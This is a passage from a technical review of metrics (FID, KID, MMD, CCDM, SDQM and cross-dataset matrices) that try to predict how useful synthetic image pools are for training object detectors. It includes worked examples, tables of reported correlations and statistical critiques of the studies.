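A source might suit one detector and not another if the other already rejects the false alarms that the source would train it to avoid. Distractors in randomised scenes are meant to provide this training, and Tremblay and colleagues found that removing them lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 1.1 points. But each of these experiments used one detector, so they only suggest that detectors might differ. The distances are also harder to compare than ordinary scores because they come from a feature space that changes with every training set.

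### An experiment to separate the causes

Hofmeijer and colleagues recommend synthetic images for controlled tests of detectors. The same approach would work for training if experimenters changed only one property of the images and one part of the detector at a time. Each experiment needs two versions of the images, two versions of the detector, and a single set of real test photographs.

| Suspected cause | Change to the images | Change to the detector | Result that would support it |
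|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | More varied surfaces on the same objects | Convolutional or transformer backbone with equal pre-training | The convolutional version gains more |
| Changes to pre-trained features | The same change of surfaces | Same backbone, trainable or frozen | The trainable version gains more |
| Object size | Some large objects replaced by small ones | Separate or shared prediction layers for different sizes | The version with separate layers gains more on small objects |
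| Box matching | The same number of objects, overlapping instead of apart | One-to-one matching, or several matches per object with suppression | The one-to-one version gains more on crowded photographs |

YOLO26 would be convenient for the last test because it has both kinds of head on one backbone. Comparing a YOLO model with a DETR would change the backbone, the pre-training and the matching all at once, so any difference in results could come from any of the three.

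The quantity to report is the gain of one version of the detector minus the gain of the other. If better textures add 6 points for the convolutional version and 2 for the transformer, the difference is 4. Its standard error is 2σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation between training runs and n is the number of runs for each combination. If σ is 1 point and each combination is run four times, the standard error is 1 point, so a difference of 4 would be convincing and a difference of 1 would not. Four tests of this size would take 64 training runs.

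## Predicting a source's value without training the detector

The surest way to measure a pool's value is to train the detector on it and then test the detector on real images. This is slow when there are many pools, so researchers have looked for a score that ranks them before any training by comparing each one with a set of real images.

If such a score depends only on the images and their labels, it ranks the sources in the same order for every detector, so it can predict the source effect but not the detector-source interaction. In the railway experiment, for example, DEIM's and YOLO11's rankings of six pools had a correlation of 0.49. If we treat rankings as arrows again, the best compromise lies halfway between the two and has a correlation of √((1 + 0.49)/2) = 0.86 with each. No image-based score could have a correlation above 0.86 with both rankings.

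### Distances between two sets of images

The usual scores were designed to judge image generators. Like density and coverage, they compare images by their features in a pre-trained network.

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It uses features from Inception, a network trained on ImageNet, and treats each set of images as a bell-shaped cloud with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ:

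FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the real images have mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and the synthetic ones have mean 11 and standard deviation 1, FID is 1 + 1 = 2.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares images in pairs. A function k, called the kernel, measures how similar two images' features are. For real images x and x′ and synthetic images y and y′,

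MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

If the average similarity is 0.6 between two real images, 0.7 between two synthetic images, and 0.5 between a real and a synthetic image, then MMD² = 0.6 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.3. If both sets came from the same distribution, the three averages would be equal and MMD² would be zero. A common similarity measure is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which falls from 1 for identical features towards 0 for very different ones.

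*Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), a version of MMD² that uses Inception features and the kernel k(x, y) = (xᵀy/d + 1)³, where d is the number of features. The KID estimate is right on average at any sample size, but Bińkowski and colleagues proved that FID has no such estimate. The error in FID also depends on the generator, so *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) warns against relying on correlations calculated from FID.

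FID and KID can both miss differences between real and synthetic images. Suppose a feature is −1 in half the real images and +1 in the other half, while in the synthetic images it follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. FID is zero because the means and standard deviations match. KID is also zero on average, because its kernel compares only the averages of the values, their squares and their cubes. MMD with a Gaussian kernel would detect the difference.

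FID, KID and MMD don't use boxes or labels. Deleting half of a pool's boxes would make a detector trained on that pool much worse but leave all three distances unchanged. The number and size of the objects affect these distances only by changing the features of the whole image.

### A metric that groups images by content

Nam and colleagues used 20 sets of real drone footage to test how composition affects ordinary distances. Some sets were random samples of the same footage as the reference images, and others were random samples of footage from elsewhere. One came from the same footage but was narrowed to a single dominant class, sequence or range of object sizes. They argue that a good metric should rank these three kinds in that order. The table gives mean ranks, where 1 is the closest to the reference.

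| Distance | Same footage, balanced | Other footage, balanced | Same footage, narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 2.75 | 12.50 | 6.50 |
| KID | 2.50 | 10.75 | 6.75 |
| MMD, CLIP features | 5.50 | 5.25 | 13.25 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein, DINOv2 features | 5.00 | 5.25 | 13.25 |

FID and KID rank the narrowed set above balanced footage from elsewhere. Only the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares the pattern of distances within each set, puts all three sets in the expected order, and only by a small margin. Nam and colleagues report no detector scores for these sets, so the expected order is an assumption.

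Their own metric, Conditional-Composition Domain Match (CCDM), adds the missing information to any ordinary distance D. It first sorts the images into groups by number of objects (at most one, two to five, or six or more) and by average box size (four ranges), which makes up to 12 groups. A finer version also splits each group by the most common class in the image. CCDM then measures D between the real and synthetic images within each group, and averages the results using the real images' proportions as weights. It skips any group with fewer than four images in either set. Finally it adds a penalty for wrong proportions:

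CCDM = average D within groups + D between the whole sets × JSD.

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of proportions. If p is a group's share of the real images, q its share of the synthetic ones, and m the mean of p and q,

JSD = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m).

In an invented example, images fall into two groups, sparse and crowded. Half the real images are crowded, but only a tenth of the synthetic ones are. D is 2 for sparse images, 4 for crowded ones and 5 for the whole sets. The average D within groups is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, JSD is 0.10, and CCDM is 3 + 5 × 0.10 = 3.5.

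Because the average skips groups missing from the pool, leaving out the worst images can improve the score. If the pool had no crowded images, the average would include only the sparse group and fall to 2. JSD would rise to 0.22, and CCDM would be 2 + 5 × 0.22 = 3.1 if D between the whole sets stayed at 5. The score would be better than with the crowded images unless D rose to about 7. The JSD penalty also shrinks as the synthetic images become more realistic, because CCDM multiplies JSD by D.

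### Results on COCO and VisDrone

Nam and colleagues tested 16 ordinary distances, both alone and with coarse and fine grouping, on the FLUX pools described earlier plus one or two real training sets. The table shows the rank correlation between closeness to the real images and the mAP of a YOLOv8m detector. The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far one set's features would have to move to match the other's, averaged over many directions.

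| Metric | COCO | VisDrone |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 0.912 | 0.889 |
| KID | 0.888 | 0.833 |
| MMD, CLIP features | 0.921 | 0.853 |
| MMD, DINOv2 features | 0.563 | 0.946 |
| Sliced Wasserstein, CLIP features | 0.951 | 0.682 |
| CCDM, fine groups, multi-scale MMD, CLIP features | 0.976 | 0.862 |
| CCDM, coarse groups, MMD, DINOv2 features | 0.529 | 0.957 |

On each dataset, the best of 32 versions of CCDM beats every ordinary distance, with 0.976 against 0.951 on COCO and 0.957 against 0.946 on VisDrone. But the best version is different for each dataset, and each does worse than plain FID on the other dataset. The researchers also knew which versions were best only after training the detectors.

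They do offer a reason for changing the grouping. COCO had 5,000 reference images and VisDrone only 548, which is too few to fill many fine groups. Choosing the grouping by the number of reference images improves 11 of the 16 distances on COCO and 12 on VisDrone, so grouping tends to help. But fine grouping lowers FID's correlation on COCO to 0.007, because the typical group has about 16 images, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix with 2,048 rows and columns. The number of reference images also doesn't determine which distance or feature network to choose.

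The earlier test on drone footage doesn't help with that choice either. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance with DINOv2 features was the only ordinary distance to pass it, but its correlation with mAP on VisDrone is −0.375, whereas FID, which failed, has a correlation of 0.889.

A high correlation is also easy to reach on these pools. As with two detectors' rankings, a metric that gets only the order of the guidance settings right has an expected correlation of 0.89 over the 18 COCO pools. Without the real training sets, FID reaches 0.88, so it may reflect little except guidance.

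The winning version of CCDM also correlates with mAP on COCO within each of the three guidance settings. The rank correlations, calculated from the published scores, are 0.64, 0.77 and 0.60. Choosing the synthetic pool with the best CCDM score would give an mAP of 0.194, compared with 0.199 for the best pool and an average of 0.188 for pools with guidance 1.

### Removing labels

In a separate experiment on composition, Nam and colleagues deleted the labels of the rarest classes from 30,000 synthetic images, going from 80 classes to 10 in six steps. The detector's mAP fell from 0.325 to 0.031. FID stayed at 11.81 because the pixels never changed, while CCDM rose from 0.0113 to 0.0158. Over the six steps, CCDM's rank correlation with the loss of accuracy was 0.94.

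This confirms that ordinary distances can't detect bad labels, but it is an easy test for CCDM, because counting the classes would have ranked the six versions perfectly. CCDM's score changed in the right direction, but perhaps by too little. In the main COCO experiment, a pool with a CCDM score of 0.0158 produced a detector with an mAP of 0.188, six times the 0.031 here. The version of CCDM used in the label experiment isn't specified, so the two scores may not be on the same scale. If they are, a pool without most of its labels could score as well as one of the better complete pools.

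In a more realistic test, the researchers varied the composition of 3,000-image pools by oversampling certain images, such as those with many objects or small objects. This time they used the same version of CCDM for all four collections. They also tried a score based only on boxes and labels, which could not rank the original 18 pools because they had the same layouts.

| Pools | FID | CCDM | Boxes and labels only |
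|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, real images | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| COCO, synthetic images | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Open Images, real images | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| NuImages, real images | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

With the version fixed, CCDM and FID perform almost equally well. Rebuilding the synthetic COCO test with three random seeds gave average correlations of 0.847 for CCDM and 0.834 for FID, with standard deviations of about 0.03. FID can perform this well without labels because selecting crowded images also changes how the pool looks.

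### Changing the detector

Some version of CCDM predicts accuracy best for each of the four detectors that Nam and colleagues tested on the COCO pools, but the best version varies by detector.

| Detector | Best ordinary distance | Best version of CCDM | Version that won with YOLOv8m |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8m | 0.951 | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| YOLOv8-s | 0.968 | 0.981 | 0.961 |
| YOLO11-m | 0.974 | 0.981 | 0.968 |
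| RT-DETR-l | 0.970 | 0.974 | 0.928 |

A version of CCDM chosen using YOLOv8m and kept for the other three detectors would have done worse than the best ordinary distance on each of them. That comparison is slightly unfair to CCDM, since it lets the ordinary distance change with the detector. But the sliced Wasserstein distance with CLIP features, the best ordinary distance for YOLOv8m, would also have done better on all three, with correlations of 0.965, 0.974 and 0.951.

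CCDM needs labels for the real reference images, but a detector can supply them. Its correlation on COCO was 0.936 with labels from YOLOv8m and 0.965 with labels from Grounding-DINO, a detector that takes class names as text. The sliced Wasserstein distance reached 0.951 without labels.

Since all 18 pools came from one generator, the experiment can't show whether any of these metrics could choose between different generators.

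### Six generators and seven amounts

Marian and colleagues compared six generators, including GANs, diffusion models and a hybrid of the two, and reached a much less optimistic conclusion. They made 3,000 images with each generator for three single-class detection tasks: pedestrians in Cityscapes, potted plants in COCO, and traffic signs. They added the images to the real training set in seven different amounts and trained YOLOv11 both from random weights and from COCO weights.

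The table gives mAP in percent on real test images. The best result is the highest mAP among 42 combinations of generator and amount. For three of the six cases, the researchers retrained the baseline and the best combination with three random seeds.

| Task and starting weights | Real images only | Best with synthetic images | Gain | Mean gain over three seeds (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
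| Pedestrians, random | 45.6 | 49.1 | 3.5 | not repeated |
| Potted plants, random | 16.0 | 20.9 | 4.9 | not repeated |
| Traffic signs, random | 93.0 | 94.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 (1.1 to 1.5) |
| Pedestrians, COCO | 64.3 | 65.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 (−2.7 to 2.7) |
| Potted plants, COCO | 49.2 | 49.8 | 0.6 | −0.8 (−4.5 to 2.9) |
| Traffic signs, COCO | 99.5 | 99.5 | 0.0 | not repeated |

Both small gains from COCO weights disappeared when the researchers repeated the runs. Picking the highest of 42 scores makes this likely, since random variation with a standard deviation of 1 point would alone put the highest about 2.2 points above the average. The gain for traffic signs persisted, but nobody repeated the runs behind the two largest gains.

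With COCO weights, a metric has little to predict. If the true differences between generators have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and each training run adds random variation with a standard deviation of 1 point, even a metric that matched the true differences exactly would have an expected Pearson correlation of only 0.45 with the measured scores.

### Removing the effect of quantity

The number of added images can affect both a detector's accuracy and a metric's value, which can make a useless metric look good. In this invented example, each cell gives the detector's mAP and then the pool's distance from the real images:

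| | 10% added | 100% added |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 20, distance 9 | 26, distance 5 |
| Generator B | 18, distance 8 | 24, distance 4 |

Across all four cells, a smaller distance goes with a higher mAP (rank correlation 0.6). But at each amount, generator B has the smaller distance and the lower mAP.

Marian and colleagues corrected for this by fitting one straight line to mAP and another to the metric, each against the amount of added data. They then correlated the deviations from these lines. In the example, generator A is 1 point above the line for mAP and 0.5 above the line for distance, while B is below each line by the same amount, so the apparent agreement between the metric and mAP becomes perfect disagreement.

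In these experiments, this correction weakened many correlations and changed which metrics seemed to work. With random starting weights, no correlation was statistically significant before the correction, but a few were afterwards. The correlations were clearest for potted plants, where a KID-type distance had a corrected correlation of 0.47 with mAP (counting agreement as positive) and a sliced Wasserstein distance had 0.45. No metric worked consistently across all three tasks.

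With COCO weights, the only correlation that remained significant was for traffic signs, where mAP was already about 99.5 and the choice of generator hardly mattered. The other results were unstable. On potted plants, for example, the correlation between a measure of generator overfitting and mAP across the six generators was −0.77 when the added images equalled 25 percent of the real set, and +0.77 at 50 percent.

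The researchers also checked which generator a team would have chosen using each metric at three fixed amounts. For potted plants, choosing by the KID-type distance would have led to the best generator all three times when training started from random weights. For pedestrians, choosing by the metric with the lowest regret would never have led to the best generator, but the chosen generators scored only 0.3 points below the best on average. The researchers selected these metrics after seeing the results, so a team choosing one in advance should expect to do worse.

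### A score fitted to detector results

In *SDQM*, first released in October 2025, Zenith, Zumbrun and colleagues (2026) combined many measurements into one score, the Synthetic Dataset Quality Metric. The measurements compare real and synthetic images by brightness, box shapes, object positions, numbers of objects and features from a pre-trained network, and include how easily a classifier can tell the two sets apart. The researchers then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict a detector's mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 from these measurements.

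The detector was YOLO11n, the smallest YOLO11 model, trained for only ten epochs. The data came from three pairs of real and synthetic image collections, showing aircraft from above, vehicles from above, and industrial metal parts. Zenith and colleagues drew hundreds of subsets from them, chosen to vary in how closely the synthetic images matched the real ones. On held-out subsets, SDQM had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with mAP but a rank correlation of only 0.68.

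The measurement with the strongest individual correlation, V-information, itself requires training a detector:

V-information = H(before) − H(after).

H is the average of −log₂ p over real images, where p is the probability that the detector gives to the correct answer. "Before" means YOLO11n with its COCO weights, and "after" means the same model trained on the synthetic set for ten epochs with its backbone frozen. If the detector always gave the correct answer a probability of 1/8 before training and 1/2 afterwards, H would fall from 3 to 1, so V-information would be 2.

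SDQM therefore uses one ten-epoch run of YOLO11n to help predict the result of another. This may be useful, but it still requires training. The results also don't show whether the score would work for a different detector, or whether the ranking after ten epochs matches the ranking after full training.

The correlation of 0.87 probably overstates how well SDQM would rank sources for a new task. The researchers mixed subsets from all three collections before dividing them into training and evaluation data, so the random forest was tested on the same collections it was trained on. Part of the correlation could come from learned differences in difficulty between the collections. The comparison with older metrics, the best of which reached 0.59, also favours SDQM, because those metrics had not been fitted to detector results.

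### A matrix of training and test sets

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Dataset Evaluation Based on Generalized Cross Validation*, proposed a method that requires training the detector. They trained a YOLOv5s detector on each of three datasets, tested each detector on all three, and measured AP for vehicles at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Test images | Detector trained on KITTI | Detector trained on BDD100K | Detector trained on Virtual KITTI |
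|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.985 | 0.642 | 0.618 |
| BDD100K | 0.256 | 0.712 | 0.365 |
| Virtual KITTI | 0.759 | 0.885 | 0.936 |

They divide each detector's scores by its score on its own dataset. The detector trained on Virtual KITTI scores 0.936 on that dataset and 0.618 on KITTI, so its relative score on KITTI is 66 percent. On BDD100K it is 39 percent. A weighted average of the two gives a "simulation quality" of 0.49. The weights depend on how well the detectors trained on real images do on Virtual KITTI relative to their own datasets. As a result, BDD100K gets 62 percent of the weight, although Virtual KITTI is a copy of KITTI. A second average with different weights, meant to measure how widely the synthetic data is useful, gives 0.45.

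Dividing by the detector's own synthetic score can put two sources in the wrong order. A source whose detector scores 0.50 on the source's images and 0.25 on photographs gets a ratio of 0.50. A second source, whose detector scores 0.90 and 0.40, gets only 0.44, although it is better for photographs. A team that has already filled in the matrix could compare the scores on photographs directly. Song and colleagues evaluated only one synthetic dataset, so they didn't test whether their scores rank sources correctly.

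### Why the verdicts differ

Predicting mAP from the metrics was much harder in the experiments of Marian and colleagues than in those of Nam and colleagues. Nam and colleagues trained only on synthetic images, and one generator setting explained most of the differences in mAP. Marian and colleagues also trained every detector on the same real images, which narrows the differences between generators. A distance between images can show that a higher guidance setting makes pictures less like photographs, but using it to compare six generators that fail in different ways is harder.

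The number of images may matter just as much. Marian and colleagues calculated distances from 153 or 179 images, to keep the comparison fair across amounts. When Nam and colleagues cut their COCO pools to 250 images, FID's correlation with mAP fell from 0.88 to −0.23, but KID's only from 0.85 to 0.68. This could explain why a KID-type distance gave one of the clearer signals in the smaller samples. FCD, which applies FID's formula to CLIP features, still reached 0.88 with 250 images per pool, so not every distance does poorly with small samples.

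Another reason for SDQM's high correlation is that its developers fitted it to detector results from the same three collections. No study has tested one metric, fixed in advance, on several unrelated sources with several detectors, so the findings don't contradict one another.

### The cost of a short training run

Nam and colleagues needed 12.7 minutes to calculate CCDM for a pool, about a sixth of the 1.3 hours that training YOLOv8m took on the same processor.

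Zenith and colleagues report that computing SDQM took 6 minutes 21 seconds, while training YOLO11n for 500 epochs took more than 11 hours. But the random forest learned to predict the detector's score after ten epochs of training, not 500. Ten epochs would take about 13 minutes at the same speed, so SDQM is about twice as fast as the training it replaces, not a hundred times as fast.

Unlike an image distance such as FID, a short training run uses the actual detector, so it can pick up that detector's preference for one source over another, and bad labels or missing classes lower its score directly. But it needs labelled photographs for testing, whereas FID needs only unlabelled ones, and the early ranking of the pools may change later in training. None of these studies compares its metric with a shortened run that uses the same amount of compute, which is the comparison a team would most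 want to see.

Combining the two approaches could save more time. Calculating CCDM for all 18 COCO pools takes 3.8 hours, and fully training on the two pools with the best scores takes another 2.6. The total is 6.4 hours, compared with 23.4 for training on every pool. The best pool is one of the two. However, this uses the version of CCDM that did best on COCO, which was identified only after the results were known. A team with a new dataset wouldn't know which version to use, so it would be safer to train on more than two of the top-scoring pools.
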